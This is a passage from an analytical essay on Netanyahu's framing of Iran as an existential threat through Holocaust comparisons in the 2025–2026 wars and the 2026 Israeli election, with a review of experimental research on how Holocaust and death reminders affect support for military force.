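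The opposition, which had narrowly failed to dissolve parliament and force an election on 12 June, backed the attack within a day. Its leader, Yair Lapid, said that the government "needs to be toppled, but not in the midst of an existential fight" (Goldenberg (2025), *Israel's opposition leader rallies behind Iran operation, after months of criticizing Netanyahu*). Benny Gantz, who had called Iran's leaders "very rational people" as army chief in 2012 and now led a party, also supported the attack. So did Avigdor Liberman, Naftali Bennett and Yair Golan, the leader of the left-wing Democrats (JNS, *Israeli opposition leaders rally behind military campaign against Iran*). On 16 June three opposition parties, citing the war, voted with the coalition against a no-confidence motion from Hadash-Ta'al, a mostly Arab alliance (Maki (2025), *Citing War on Iran, Zionist Opposition Back Netanyahu*).

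Lapid's remark is the clearest example in the record of an Israeli politician suspending opposition because survival was at stake. Al Majalla's *Fact or fear?* applies securitization theory to the war and argues that Netanyahu reduced a complicated problem to a choice between attacking and perishing, which kept other options from being considered. This describes his speech accurately but explains the opposition's behaviour less convincingly, because Israeli parties usually support a government at war and missiles were landing on Israeli cities. One missile damaged the home of Lapid's son. Secrecy did more than rhetoric to prevent a debate before the attack, since the public had no proposal to argue about.

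Some people objected. Danny Citrinowicz, a former head of the Iran desk in military intelligence research, said that Israel should have given diplomacy a chance. He argued that an agreement would have left fewer unknowns, whereas now nobody knew where Iran's enriched uranium was. Ofer Cassif, a far-left member of parliament, predicted that the attack would prove to be a deception like the case for invading Iraq in 2003, while Golan called the American strikes "impressive, important and justified" (The National, 2025). Police detained three people at a protest in Tel Aviv, according to Maki's *MK Odeh Slams Lack of Shelters* (2025). Most Arab parties were cautious or silent.

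The Israel Democracy Institute's *Flash Survey* (2025), conducted from 15 to 17 June, found that 82 percent of Jewish respondents supported the decision to attack. Another 10 percent supported it but disliked the timing, and only 3 percent opposed it. Among Arab respondents, 11 percent supported the attack and 65 percent opposed it. Most Jewish respondents also thought it had been right to attack without a promise that the United States would join in, whereas in earlier surveys most had wanted American backing. The pollsters asked only after the attack had begun and gone well, so the figures do not show what Jewish Israelis would have said beforehand.

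Arab citizens faced the same missiles as Jews and would have been within range of the same Iranian bomb. One missile killed four people in the Arab city of Tamra. The Israel Democracy Institute's *"Rising Lion" Survey* (2025) found that about 64 percent of Arabs were very worried about their own and their families' safety, compared with 19 percent of Jews. Physical danger alone therefore cannot explain who supported the war. Holocaust memory may be part of the explanation, but so may trust in the government. Two-thirds of Jews thought that Netanyahu had attacked mainly for security reasons, while two-thirds of Arabs thought that his reasons were mainly political. Many Arab towns also had no public shelters. The survey's figures for Arabs are rough because it covered only 143 Arab respondents, but a university poll found almost the same split.

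### Two existential threats

On 24 June, the day of the ceasefire, Netanyahu (2025) told Israelis in *Historic Victory Achieved in 12 Days of Operation Rising Lion* that "we removed two existential threats", one from nuclear weapons and one from 20,000 ballistic missiles. He did not mention the Nazis this time. He said that Israel had been "in the abyss" on 7 October and could not have reached Tehran without its victories in Gaza, Lebanon and Syria. This is close to the practical explanation for the timing of the attack.

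Netanyahu was counting a forecast as a threat of annihilation. Iran did not have 20,000 missiles, and he said in the same statement that it would have threatened Israel's existence with tens of thousands "within a few years". During the war Iran fired more than 500 missiles and about 1,100 drones, which killed 31 people, and Israel and its allies intercepted about 86 percent of the missiles. On a crude calculation from those figures, 20,000 missiles would kill about 9,000 people if none were intercepted. The real number could be much higher if hospitals and power stations failed. That would be a catastrophe for a country of ten million, but Netanyahu had previously used "annihilation" only for the threat from nuclear weapons.

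Netanyahu said that Israel had sent Iran's nuclear project "to oblivion". A classified American report estimated that the strikes had set the program back by "maybe a few months", according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. Netanyahu promised to attack again if Iran tried to rebuild, and the two countries were at war again in 2026.

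## Iran, 2026: a second war and an election

Israel and the United States attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026, eight months after the ceasefire that ended the June war. By mid-April a two-week ceasefire was in force, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Netanyahu hails blow dealt to Iran as Israel commemorates Holocaust*, and by mid-June Washington and Tehran were close to an agreement. On 27 October Israelis voted in their first general election since the Hamas attack of 2023. Netanyahu's public account of the danger from Iran changed several times along the way:

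| Date | What Netanyahu told Israelis |
|---|---|
| 24 June 2025 | Israel had removed two existential threats |
| 13 April 2026 | He had kept his promise that there would be no second Holocaust |
| A week later | Israel and the United States had removed "an immediate existential threat" |
| 15 June 2026 | Israel had pushed the danger of annihilation away "for years" |
| 22 October 2026 | The work was 90 percent done, but Iran was still seeking a bomb |
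| 25 October 2026 | Israel was in "real and tangible existential danger" (in a text he shared) |

A defender of Netanyahu could reconcile most of these statements, but only by reading "removed" as "postponed". Threats can return, and in June 2025 he had promised to attack again if Iran rebuilt. The last three statements are harder to reconcile. If Israel had gained years in June, then by October either Iran had recovered much faster than he expected or one of the two statements was exaggerated.

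### Reasons for the second war

In June 2025 Netanyahu had based his case on a uranium stockpile that inspectors had measured and on secret intelligence about work on a weapon. After the April ceasefire he defended the new war on broader grounds. In his speech for Holocaust Remembrance Day, quoted in JNS's *‘Operation Roaring Lion’ thwarted Iran’s plans for nuclear Holocaust* (2026), he said that Iran's rulers had sought nuclear bombs and tens of thousands of ballistic missiles "intended to annihilate us". He said they had also armed groups around Israel and spread a fanatical ideology on every continent, and that Israeli and American pilots were defending Europe as well. He gave these reasons after the fact, so they are poor evidence of what persuaded his ministers, or Trump, in February.

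On 15 June, Netanyahu took reporters' questions for the first time since March, while critics at home attacked the emerging American agreement with Iran. Eichner (2026), in *Netanyahu*, quotes his reply to people who asked what Israel had achieved. He said Iran "was racing toward a nuclear weapon right before Operation Rising Lion", and without Israeli action "all of you would have been in danger of mass death". Four months into the 2026 war, he was still relying on what Iran had been doing before Rising Lion, the June 2025 operation.

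He had declared the threats removed in June 2025, so he needed to explain why they had returned by February. He could have said that the enriched uranium had survived or that Iran was replacing its missiles. Either would have been a serious reason, but giving it would have meant admitting that the first war had achieved less than he had claimed.

By October, Netanyahu was describing a larger aim. He told the Israeli outlet Arutz Sheva that he had instructed the Mossad and the army that the only acceptable solution was to bring down the regime (Baruch and Kempinski, 2026, *נתניהו באזהרה קיומית*, "Netanyahu in an existential warning"). In June 2025 he had told ministers that negotiations would follow the strikes. The new aim fits the 1938 comparison better than anything he proposed in 2012 or 2015, because if Iran's rulers are like Hitler, no damage to their centrifuges will make them safe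 neighbours. A government can stop once it has confirmed that an enrichment plant is destroyed, but a war against a regime has no natural end until the regime falls. The new aim also gives Iran's rulers a very strong reason to want a bomb, and Steven David had warned that leaders facing the end of their rule are the most likely to use one.

The American role also changed, from joining on the tenth day of the war in 2025 to attacking on the first day in 2026. Netanyahu told Baruch and Kempinski that before the 2025 war he had shown Trump the Israeli plan and, on the fourth slide, invited him to send B-2 bombers against Fordow. If Trump declined, Israel would do it alone, "but it's harder". Netanyahu said he had meant to inform the president, not to ask permission, because "our existence is not a matter for negotiation". This account is hard to reconcile with his national security adviser's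 statement in 2025 that Israel "didn't ask" the Americans to take part. Netanyahu told the story while campaigning, and it made him look both independent of Trump and close to him.

In 2012, Israeli ministers, generals and the public all hesitated to strike Iran, partly because the United States would not help. In 2026, American aircraft took part from the first day, which removed much of the basis for that hesitation. The war is therefore weak evidence that Israelis had become more receptive to warnings of annihilation.

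### What survived the strikes

Wrecking an enrichment plant is much easier than finding a few hundred kilograms of uranium, which can travel in containers about the size of diving cylinders. The IAEA later estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent when the June 2025 war began, a little more than in May. Its inspectors could not return to the bombed enrichment plants to find out what had happened to the uranium. So after the first war, outsiders knew that Iran had lost buildings, centrifuges and scientists, but not how much usable uranium it still had.

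Netanyahu gave his own assessment of the second war. In April he said Israel had destroyed large portions of Iran's nuclear, missile and drone programs. His June list, as Eichner quotes it, included nuclear scientists, the regime's leaders, nuclear facilities, missiles and "the vast majority of the factories", but not the uranium. He had ordered the war and was answering people who doubted it had been worthwhile, so his assessment cannot replace an inspection. His October claim that Iran was renewing its nuclear program needs the same caution, because he made it five days before an election and the published interview gives no quantities, sites or dates.

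Missing uranium gives any Israeli government good reason to stay worried, and it meant Netanyahu had no grounds to announce after either war that the danger had gone.

### Natanz beside Auschwitz

Netanyahu recorded his Remembrance Day speech at Yad Vashem without a live audience because of wartime security restrictions. He said that if Israel had not acted, people might have remembered Natanz, Fordow, Isfahan and Parchin the way they remember Auschwitz, Treblinka, Majdanek and Sobibor. According to Ynet's *Netanyahu vows no second Holocaust at Yad Vashem*, he recalled promising every year that there would be no second Holocaust and added, "This year, we fulfilled it."

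The Nazis murdered people at the four camps, about 1.1 million at Auschwitz alone. Of the Iranian sites, Natanz and Fordow enriched uranium and Isfahan processed it. Inspectors suspected that Iran had tested explosives for a weapon at Parchin, a military base, some twenty years earlier. An Iranian bomb would have killed people in Israel, not at these sites. To accept the comparison, a listener has to accept all the forecasts that Netanyahu had been defending since 2006, including the one that Iran's rulers would use a bomb despite Israel's power to retaliate. By April 2026 he was speaking of the attack he had forecast as a catastrophe that Israel had escaped.

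He went further a week later at the Memorial Day ceremony on Mount Herzl, where, The Times of Israel reports, he said that the Iranian regime "planned another Holocaust" and that Israel and the United States had "dismantled that machinery of destruction in advance". He was now claiming that Iran had planned a Holocaust, rather than that one might have happened. The public evidence suggests that Iran planned to be able to build a bomb, and perhaps to put one on a missile. It does not include a plan to drop one on Israel, and in 2025 neither American intelligence nor, apparently, Israeli officials believed that Khamenei had even ordered a weapon. Netanyahu also called the threat "immediate", although dismantling a danger "in advance" is preventive.

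It is hard to say what could prove him wrong. If Iran never attacks Israel with a nuclear weapon, he can say that the wars prevented it. If Iran rebuilds, that confirms his view of the regime. The clearest evidence against him would be an Iran that got the bomb and left it unused for decades, but Israel's policy is to keep Iran from ever getting it. All successful prevention raises a similar problem. Doctors can test a vaccine by comparing people who received it with people who did not, but no such comparison is possible for Iran.

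Some indirect evidence could still count.

- **Iranian records.** The Mossad stole a nuclear archive from Tehran in 2018, so documents about such decisions exist. If the regime fell, its files might show whether its leaders had ordered a bomb and what they meant to do with it.
- **Earlier forecasts.** Netanyahu's 2006 claim that Iran's program called for 25 bombs a year was badly wrong, which is a reason to discount his later forecasts, though not to dismiss them.
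- **Behaviour under attack.** Iran's rulers accepted ceasefires in both wars and were negotiating with the United States by June 2026. Rulers who did not care whether they survived would have had little reason to do either. They may only have been buying time, but that too suggests they expected to need it.

Netanyahu's wording makes the claim even harder to test. "Might" could mean a one-in-a-hundred chance, and at those odds a second Holocaust would very probably not have happened even without the war. It is also impossible to fulfil in a particular year a promise that something will never happen. He can only have kept it so far, as his own warning six months later made clear.

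Other parts of the speech weaken the comparison. Netanyahu contrasted the helpless Jews of the 1940s with a state "stronger than ever", and this contrast was Yehuda Bauer's main reason for calling the Auschwitz analogy false. Netanyahu also said that those who seek to destroy Israel now bring destruction on themselves "on a scale they could not have imagined". As a deterrent, this threat makes sense only if Israel's enemies care about being destroyed. A listener who believed the threat would have less reason to think an Iranian bomb meant another Treblinka.

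Netanyahu asked what would have happened if the Jews had had a state before the Holocaust, or if Europe had acted earlier against Germany. He then said that "there are no 'ifs' in history", although his claim about Natanz was also counterfactual.

At the same ceremony, President Isaac Herzog said Israelis had not risen "from the ashes of the crematoria" only to destroy themselves by quarrelling with one another. Like Rivlin in 2015, he drew a lesson from the Holocaust that had no bearing on whether to bomb Iran.

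### A mushroom cloud over Tel Aviv

Two days before the election, Netanyahu posted an AI-generated picture of a nuclear explosion in what looked like Tel Aviv, along with a text by the right-wing commentator Yuval Bloomberg that he called important. Several news reports attributed the text to Netanyahu himself. He had clearly endorsed it, but quoting someone else also gave him a little distance from it.

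Bloomberg wrote that nothing else would matter if Iran got nuclear weapons. He listed the subjects of the campaign, including Qatar, military conscription and the ultra-Orthodox, and called them "one giant smokescreen", as translated in *Netanyahu posts image of atomic bomb over Tel Aviv* (Azulay, 2026). He asked who would care about these controversies if two atomic bombs fell on central Israel. The subjects on his list were awkward for Netanyahu. "Warnings", for example, referred to whether anyone had alerted the prime minister before the Hamas attack, according to La Capital's *Netanyahu advierte sobre un “segundo Holocausto” si pierde las elecciones* (2026).

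According to the Argentine newspaper, Bloomberg ended the text by writing that anyone who cared about their own or their family's survival should feel their hand tremble before voting for someone who could not complete the mission, because they would be exposing their family to the risk of a second Holocaust. In 1981 Begin had suggested that his rival would have let Iraq build its bomb, but the message Netanyahu was now passing on put the responsibility on the individual voter.

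Netanyahu's 2026 appeal framed Iran as an existential threat with unusually little supporting argument. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Election* (2026) quotes him asking the public to "put aside the disputes" and think only about finishing the work in Iran. His 2012 cartoon bomb illustrated an argument, with stages of enrichment and a date by which Iran would complete them. The 2026 picture showed only the explosion, and the quoted parts of the text don't mention how close Iran was to a bomb.

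The text did contain a deadline. In the translation given by i24NEWS's *'Israel is in existential danger,' Netanyahu shares AI image of nuclear blast* (2026), Israel had "another two years of Trump to finish the work in Iran", and future generations would not forgive it for missing the opportunity. Begin's deadline had depended on when a reactor would start up, and Barak's on how many centrifuges were under a mountain. This one depended on the American electoral calendar, so it would have stood even if Iran had stopped all nuclear work.

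Gadi Eisenkot, the former army chief whose new party, Yashar, was Netanyahu's main rival, answered within hours. He called Netanyahu hysterical and accused him of using "the same old method of lies and scare tactics" and of threatening Israelis with mass destruction after failing to achieve the war's objectives against Iran. Yair Golan, leader of the left-wing Democrats, asked that someone keep the prime minister away from social media. The attempt to push every other subject aside led to an argument about Netanyahu. The news reports quote rival politicians but no survivors or historians, although both groups had argued publicly over his comparisons in 2012 and 2015.

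Several outlets noticed that Netanyahu's warning conflicted with his earlier statements. Sweden Herald's *Netanyahu Shares AI Image of Nuclear Bomb Over Tel Aviv* (2026) set it beside his 2025 claim that Israel had averted nuclear annihilation. Critics had also accused him of wanting to restart the war to influence or delay the vote, which he denied. Eyal Zamir, the army chief who had presented the June 2025 plan to ministers, reportedly said in a private meeting that he saw no operational need to strike Iran before the election. If the report is accurate, Zamir did not think the danger required action within days, though he may still have agreed with Netanyahu about the danger over the next two years.

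### The vote

According to Politics Today's *Netanyahu Loses His Majority but Israel’s Opposition Has No Clear Path* (2026), Netanyahu's Likud came first with 27 seats, but he and his allies won only 53 of the 120. PBS News' *Netanyahu’s party claims Israeli election 'stolen' as results show him losing majority* (2026) compares this with the 68 they held at their peak. Some of those 68 had joined the government between elections, so the fairer comparison is with the 64 seats they won in 2022.

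| Bloc | Seats won in 2022 | Seats won in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Netanyahu and his allies | 64 | 53 |
| Zionist opposition parties | 46 | 48 |
| Arab-led parties | 10 | 19 |

Herzog asked Eisenkot on 8 November to form a government, after both Arab-led parties had recommended him. According to *Who will blink first?* (Azulay, 2026), Eisenkot would have to break one of three pledges to reach 61 seats: not to sit with Netanyahu, not to rely on the ultra-Orthodox and not to rely on Arab parties. The two ultra-Orthodox parties together have 13 seats, which would give him exactly 61 if both joined and nobody in his bloc defected.

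Eisenkot reached an agreement with Naftali Bennett, a former prime minister in the same bloc, on 1 December. A few days later he spoke of forming a minority "national emergency government" if he could not find broader support. His first 28 days to form a government ran out on the night of 6 December with the ultra-Orthodox talks unresolved, according to *Eisenkot's talks with ultra-Orthodox party keep Israel waiting for new government* (Stickings, 2026). *Eisenkot weighs mandate extension as haredi talks remain unresolved* (Israel National News, 2026) reports that he was considering asking for more time that day, and that the Joint List, the larger of the Arab-led parties, signalled greater support. Netanyahu remained caretaker prime minister.

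The result hardly shows that Israelis rejected the warning of a second Holocaust. The Zionist opposition gained only two seats, while the Arab-led parties gained nine. In the Arab city of Umm al-Fahm, turnout more than doubled, from about 38 percent in 2022 to almost 80 percent. Netanyahu had portrayed Arab voters as a threat on election day, which may have brought some of them out, according to Politics Today. So a good part of his loss probably came from citizens who had mostly opposed the 2025 attack on Iran and were never likely to vote for him.

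Netanyahu was also competing with small parties on the right. He spent much of the Arutz Sheva interview pleading with supporters of two of them, led by the former general Ofer Winter and the economist Yaron Zelekha, not to waste their votes. Neither party won a seat, so any right-wing votes they received took seats from Netanyahu's bloc without anyone having changed their mind about Iran. The message about a second Holocaust may have been meant partly for these voters, and it could have won some of them back even as the bloc as a whole lost.

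The main candidates all treated an Iranian bomb as a threat, so voters who feared one could support any of them. Netanyahu claimed that Eisenkot thought Israel could live with a bomb, and told him through the interviewers that "we will die" with it. But as army chief in 2018, Eisenkot had said that Israel would not tolerate construction that could threaten its existence. In his reply to the picture, he accused Netanyahu of losing his nerve and failing in the war, but not of inventing the threat. The other leaders in Eisenkot's bloc, Bennett, Golan and Avigdor Liberman, had all backed the attack in June 2025.

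Voters were also judging a prime minister who had been in office on 7 October 2023, and his own allies disagreed about drafting ultra-Orthodox students. Iran was a constant theme of his campaign, but even his last-minute appeals covered other subjects. Helm (2026), in *Six controversial ways Benjamin Netanyahu has tried to salvage his election prospects*, lists both the nuclear "Holocaust" and a proposal for an economy run on cryptocurrencies. Without the picture he might have won fewer seats, or more. Finding out would have required showing it to some voters but not to others who were otherwise alike, and comparing their answers.

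## Experiments on Holocaust reminders and support for force

Researchers have run experiments in which they remind some people of death, the Holocaust or an earlier war, give others something neutral, and ask everyone the same questions about an adversary. The reminders are milder than a picture of a nuclear explosion over Tel Aviv. Because researchers assign them at random, a clear difference between large groups is good evidence that the reminder caused it, which speeches and memoirs cannot provide.

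### Borrowed history

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked 42 political science students how to resolve an invented international crisis. Details that recalled either the Second World War or Vietnam changed the students' advice, though they had no bearing on the right policy. He also asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players. They gave higher ratings when a description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional. These groups were very small, but the coaches, like generals, were experts judging their own subject, and a superficial likeness still influenced them.

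Israeli leaders make their comparisons openly, so an audience can argue with them. Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, tested open comparisons on 4,444 Americans in three surveys, having registered their hypotheses beforehand. Participants read about a crisis in 2030 and the president's response to it. In one scenario China invades Taiwan and the president proposes a strong military response. Some participants also read that he justified it by pointing to Munich, while others read no justification. Averaged over all the scenarios, a historical analogy made people more likely to hold each of these beliefs:

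| Belief | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The president chose the best strategy | 7.4 |
| The policy will succeed | 7.8 |
| Its benefits outweigh its costs | 5.8 |
| The United States has a moral obligation to act | 4.6 |
| The president has good qualities, such as competence and knowledge of history | 14.2 |

Khong argued that analogies shape policymakers' judgements of success, danger and morality, and the public seems to respond similarly. Only the Munich analogy significantly increased the sense of moral obligation. But the largest effect was on the president's image, which suggests that a leader can gain personally from citing history even if few more people support the policy as a result.

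Most of these comparisons were with a president who gave no reason at all. When he cited experts from the Defense and State Departments instead, he persuaded people about as well as he did with Munich. He did worse when he cited his gut. In the published version, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026), the researchers call analogies "just one of many potentially effective devices". If the 1938 comparison worked by stopping people from thinking, it should have beaten a dry reference to expert advice. (Israelis might respond to it more strongly than Americans reading about Taiwan.)

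In another scenario, involving a limited strike on Iran's nuclear facilities, the president cited Vietnam or the Philippine–American War to explain why he was not trying to overthrow the regime. Neither analogy had a significant effect. Blair and colleagues suspect this is because a failed war of regime change does not show that bombing will work. They did not test the 1938 comparison on Iran.

### Reminders of death

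According to terror management theory, people control their fear of death partly by clinging to their group and its values, so a reminder of death makes them more hostile to anyone who threatens either. Psychologists usually test this by asking some participants to think about their own death and others about something else.

In 2006 Tom Pyszczynski and colleagues in the United States and Iran reported such effects among American and Iranian students, according to Newswise. Live Science's *Thoughts of Mortality Turn Pacifists into Killers* reports that 40 Iranian students heard arguments for and against suicide attacks on American targets. Those who had first thought about dying were more likely to favour the attacks and to consider joining the cause. Thoughts of death also increased the American students' support for extreme military force, chiefly among conservatives. If the effect is real,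 it is therefore not limited to Israelis or to the memory of genocide.

Hirschberger, Pyszczynski and Ein-Dor (2009), in *Vulnerability and Vigilance*, tried the method on Israelis in three experiments. In the first, participants read that Iran's rhetoric was either escalating or calming down. In the second, they read about tensions with Iran and then reflected either on the passage or on what the conflict could mean for them personally. The third used rhetoric from Hezbollah and compared people who had been directly exposed to war with people who had not. The researchers asked about violence as extreme as a nuclear attack on Iran.

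Reminders of death increased support for violence when the enemy's rhetoric was escalating and when participants did not feel personally vulnerable. The effect depended on the enemy's rhetoric only among people who had experienced war.

Fear of death did not always make Israelis favour violence. They took account of what Iran seemed to intend, and thinking about what a war might do to them seems to have held them back. Similarly, in 2011 two senior ministers withdrew their support for a strike after hearing about the likely losses. If Hirschberger and colleagues are right, the thought of retaliation helps restrain people, and Netanyahu was attacking that thought when he read out McCloy's warning.

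A later paper, *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?* (Hirschberger, Pyszczynski and Ein-Dor, 2015), examined whether people reminded of death support violence because they want retribution or because they expect it to be useful. Researchers have found a shift towards retribution, and away from weighing usefulness, among Israeli Jews, Arabs and South Koreans. This resembles the complaint that existential-threat framing replaces ordinary calculation. But people want retribution for something an enemy has already done, so the finding probably applies better to Israel's mood after October 2023 than to the bombing of an unfinished reactor.

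The effects of death reminders may also be less reliable than they appeared in the early papers. When 21 laboratories tried to reproduce one of the classic experiments, they found no overall effect.

### Reminders of the Holocaust

Daphna Canetti and colleagues tested the effects of Holocaust reminders in *Collective Trauma From the Lab to the Real World* (2018). In two experiments with 57 and 61 Israeli Jews, the reminders increased support for aggressive policies against a current adversary and reduced support for compromise. They seemed to do this by strengthening participants' identification with Zionism. The effect appeared only when the researchers presented the Holocaust as a crime against Jews rather than as a crime against humanity.

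These experiments were too small to provide strong evidence. Even with only two groups, an experiment on 57 people can reliably detect only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, which would be a large effect for a brief reminder. Small experiments that find an effect therefore tend to exaggerate its size. In a field study of 152 people around Holocaust Remembrance Day, Canetti and colleagues found the same pattern as in these experiments.

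Shelef and vanderWilden (2025), in *Re-evaluating the Impact of Collective Victimhood on Conflict Attitudes*, had far more evidence about that day. Twelve national surveys between 1979 and 2021 happened to be under way around it, so they could look for a change in opinion as the day passed. Of all 192 available estimates of its effect on hawkishness, the wish to exclude outsiders, and solidarity within the group, 90 percent were not statistically significant. At the usual threshold, chance alone would make about 5 percent significant, so the day may have had some influence, but not much. They also found no effect in a panel study or in an experiment of their own.

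This is the best evidence that one more reminder of the Holocaust does not noticeably increase Israelis' support for force. It is weaker evidence about the effect of Holocaust memory as a whole, because the people surveyed before the ceremonies had also grown up with that memory. Most Israelis already saw a nuclear-armed Iran as an existential threat by 2012, so a speech could not win them over to that view. The surveys also end two years before the Hamas attack, a much more recent mass killing that Israelis now remember too.

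In *The Holocaust, the Socialization of Victimhood and Outgroup Political Attitudes in Israel*, Wayne, Damann and Fachter (2025) looked for a more lasting influence of the Holocaust. They surveyed 2,000 Jewish Israelis, half of them descendants of survivors, and analysed 98 school textbooks. Family history made little difference to attitudes towards other groups. A belief that Jews and Israelis have been victims throughout history was a better predictor of intolerance, and that belief was common throughout Israeli society.

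An earlier survey by Canetti and colleagues found a larger family effect. In their representative sample of 867 people, survivors and their descendants reacted to political violence with a stronger sense of existential threat, which was correlated with militancy and opposition to compromise. The two surveys measured different reactions, so both may be right. The newer survey fits the 1981 decision better, since Sharon and Eitan also pressed for the raid but did not share Begin's family history.

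### Judging an enemy's intentions

In the case for a preventive strike, the hardest claim to support is usually the forecast that the enemy would use the bomb. In *Perpetual ingroup victimhood as a distorted lens*, Schori-Eyal, Klar and Ben-Ami studied such judgements in people who believe that their own group is a permanent victim, persecuted by one enemy after another. People with this belief classed more outside groups as hostile. When they read about ambiguous behaviour by outsiders, they attributed it to malice more often and to neutral motives less often.

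The researchers then reminded participants of their group's historical trauma. In one experiment, the reminder increased perceptions of malice only among people who already held the belief strongly. In a larger sample, it had this effect on all participants.

This finding is the most relevant to Begin's rule that Jews should believe an enemy who threatens to destroy them. A reminder of past trauma can apparently make the same ambiguous evidence look more like proof of hostile intent, which would lower the standard of proof without anyone deciding to lower it. But the participants were judging members of other groups, not a government with a stock of uranium. Calling the suspicious reading "distorted", as the title does, also assumes that it is wrong. Israeli intelligence failed to foresee the Hamas attack of 2023, and more suspicion might have helped. Hirschberger (2018), in *Collective Trauma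 and the Social Construction of Meaning*, suggests that remembering a trauma may be adaptive for the group that suffered it. To show that reminders make people worse judges, researchers would need cases in which they know what the enemy intended.

The same belief also affects what use of force people will accept. Schori-Eyal, Klar and colleagues (2017), in *The Shadows of the Past*, asked 412 Jewish Israelis to choose how large a missile a helicopter should fire to kill a militant. The options ranged from a 40 percent chance of success with no civilian casualties to certain success with up to 20. People who agreed with statements such as "All our enemies throughout history share a common denominator – the will to annihilate us" tended to accept more casualties. They were also more likely to agree that "Harming innocents is certainly justified when our existence is being threatened", and this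 sense of entitlement statistically accounted for the link between their belief and the casualties they accepted.

Other participants drew on the same history but feared that Israel might treat other peoples as its worst enemies had treated the Jews, and they tended to accept fewer casualties. The researchers found similar patterns among 215 students during fighting in Gaza, and again when they returned to 262 of the original participants eight months later. These results are only correlations, so people who already favour force may adopt the view of history that suits them, much as sceptics say politicians choose their analogies.

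### Conflicting lessons

Klar, Schori-Eyal and Klar (2013), in *The "never again" State of Israel*, described four conflicting lessons that Israelis draw from the Holocaust. Wayne and Zhukov (2022), in *Never Again*, summarise them as follows:

- Never be a passive victim.
- Never forsake your brothers.
- Never be a passive bystander.
- Never be a perpetrator.

Begin's lessons, to believe an enemy's threats and to help other Jews, closely match the first pair. Elkana complained that most Israelis had learned only these lessons.

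Many Israelis accept lessons of both kinds. Ariely (2018), in *The burden of history(?)*, asked 500 Israeli Jews how far they agreed with each kind on a scale from 1 to 7. Agreement with inward-looking lessons, such as that Jews can rely only on themselves, averaged 5.8. Shkedi had written almost the same thing on his photograph of the jets over Auschwitz. Agreement with outward-looking lessons, such as that Israel must help persecuted peoples, averaged 5.0. Accepting one kind was almost unrelated to accepting the other. People who believed more strongly in the inward-looking lessons were harsher towards African asylum seekers, while those who believed more strongly in the outward-looking ones were more generous.

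Ariely then tried to change these attitudes. He gave 298 people one of three short texts. One presented the Holocaust as one genocide among several, another presented it as unique to the Jews, and the third discussed computer studies. He measured support for excluding asylum seekers on a scale from 1 to 6. Support averaged 4.02 among those who read about computer studies and 3.54 among those who read about several genocides. That difference is about a third of a standard deviation, less than half the minimum effect that Canetti's smallest experiment could reliably detect. Ariely says the difference explains about 7 percent of the variation in attitudes, but his test statistic implies about 2 percent.

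The text about uniquely Jewish suffering did not make people harsher. Those who read it averaged 3.70, slightly milder than those who read about computers, though chance could explain the difference. In two further experiments, with 280 and 320 people, the text about several genocides again softened attitudes a little, including those toward treating wounded Syrians in Israeli hospitals. Ariely deliberately chose unemotional textbook passages, so a prime minister's speech at Yad Vashem might have more effect.

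Wayne and Zhukov found that, among the Americans they studied, Holocaust survivors were the most willing to admit Syrian refugees. Survivors' descendants came next, especially those who had grown up talking about the Holocaust at home. The researchers also gave participants an interpretation of "never again" that stressed either protecting Jews or protecting others. This changed the views of non-Jews and of Jews without survivor relatives, but not those of survivors or their descendants. A politician's interpretation may therefore matter most to people who did not learn about the Holocaust from their own families. Survivors who settled in the United States may differ from those who settled in Israel.

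None of this shows that an outward-looking memory makes people oppose air strikes. A person can sympathize with refugees and still want to bomb a reactor, and "never be a passive bystander" can be an argument for force. Blair and colleagues note that politicians who want to intervene in humanitarian crises often invoke the Holocaust. Netanyahu also relied on this lesson when he used the 1944 letters to condemn Americans who had stood by.

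The enemy's behaviour also affects how people use Holocaust memory. Hameiri and Nadler (2017) found that Israeli Jews who believed Palestinians acknowledged the Holocaust were more willing to accept responsibility for Palestinian suffering and to apologise. Ahmadinejad, by contrast, denied the Holocaust. Israelis may have become more hostile because of Iran's own statements as well as Netanyahu's statements about Iran. These influences are hard to separate because his speeches usually repeated Iranian threats.

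### From survey answers to cabinet decisions

The experiments tested students and survey panels rather than cabinets, but this limits their relevance less than it might seem. Blair and colleagues cite work by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer showing that effects found among the public tend to reappear among elites. Ministers, like Gilovich's coaches, can probably be swayed by a misleading comparison.

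More importantly, cabinets decide differently from participants in experiments. A participant answers alone within minutes and bears none of the consequences. Begin's ministers argued for months, heard objections from their intelligence chiefs, and knew they might be blamed for a failure. Experiments on individuals cannot show whether colleagues could weaken the effect of a reminder by disagreeing or strengthen it by sharing the same fear.

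Some evidence about real decisions is at odds with the laboratory results. Taylor and Rourke (1995), in *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, examined whether the Munich and Vietnam analogies influenced members of Congress during the 1991 crisis over Iraq. Their findings went against the usual view that such analogies shape policymakers' choices.

A change in public attitudes may also be too small to matter, or may matter only to politicians who need public support. In February 2012, 63 percent of Israelis opposed Israel attacking Iran on its own. If Netanyahu had reduced that opposition by the seven points that Blair and colleagues found among Americans, 56 percent would still have been opposed. Prime ministers Begin in 1981, Olmert in 2007 and Netanyahu in 2025 all ordered attacks without asking the public first.

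Experimenters can randomly assign Holocaust reminders but not life histories, so they cannot find out what Begin would have done about Osirak if the Nazis had not murdered his family.

Canetti, Hirschberger and their colleagues measured how much violence people supported, but not how much evidence they wanted first. Researchers could test more directly whether Holocaust reminders lead people to support force on weaker evidence. They could tell some Israelis that Iran has a 1 percent chance of using a bomb and others that the chance is 5 or 20 percent, then remind half of each group of the Holocaust. They could then compare the probability at which most people approve a strike among those who were reminded and those who were not.

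## How a claim of annihilation lowers the bar: arithmetic, law and ethics

An Israeli who would approve a strike at a 1 percent chance of nuclear attack may be making an ordinary expected-value calculation rather than panicking. If the attack would kill millions of people, even a small chance of it can outweigh the more certain harm of an air raid. This calculation does not depend on memory of the Holocaust.

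### The threshold probability

Suppose a government counts only deaths and counts every death equally. Its decision then depends on four quantities:

- **p** is the probability of the catastrophe if the government does not strike.
- **L** is the loss, meaning the number of people the catastrophe would kill.
- **r** is the share of the risk that a strike removes, from 0 if it makes no difference to 1 if it ends the danger.
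- **C** is the expected number of deaths from the strike itself, including any retaliation.

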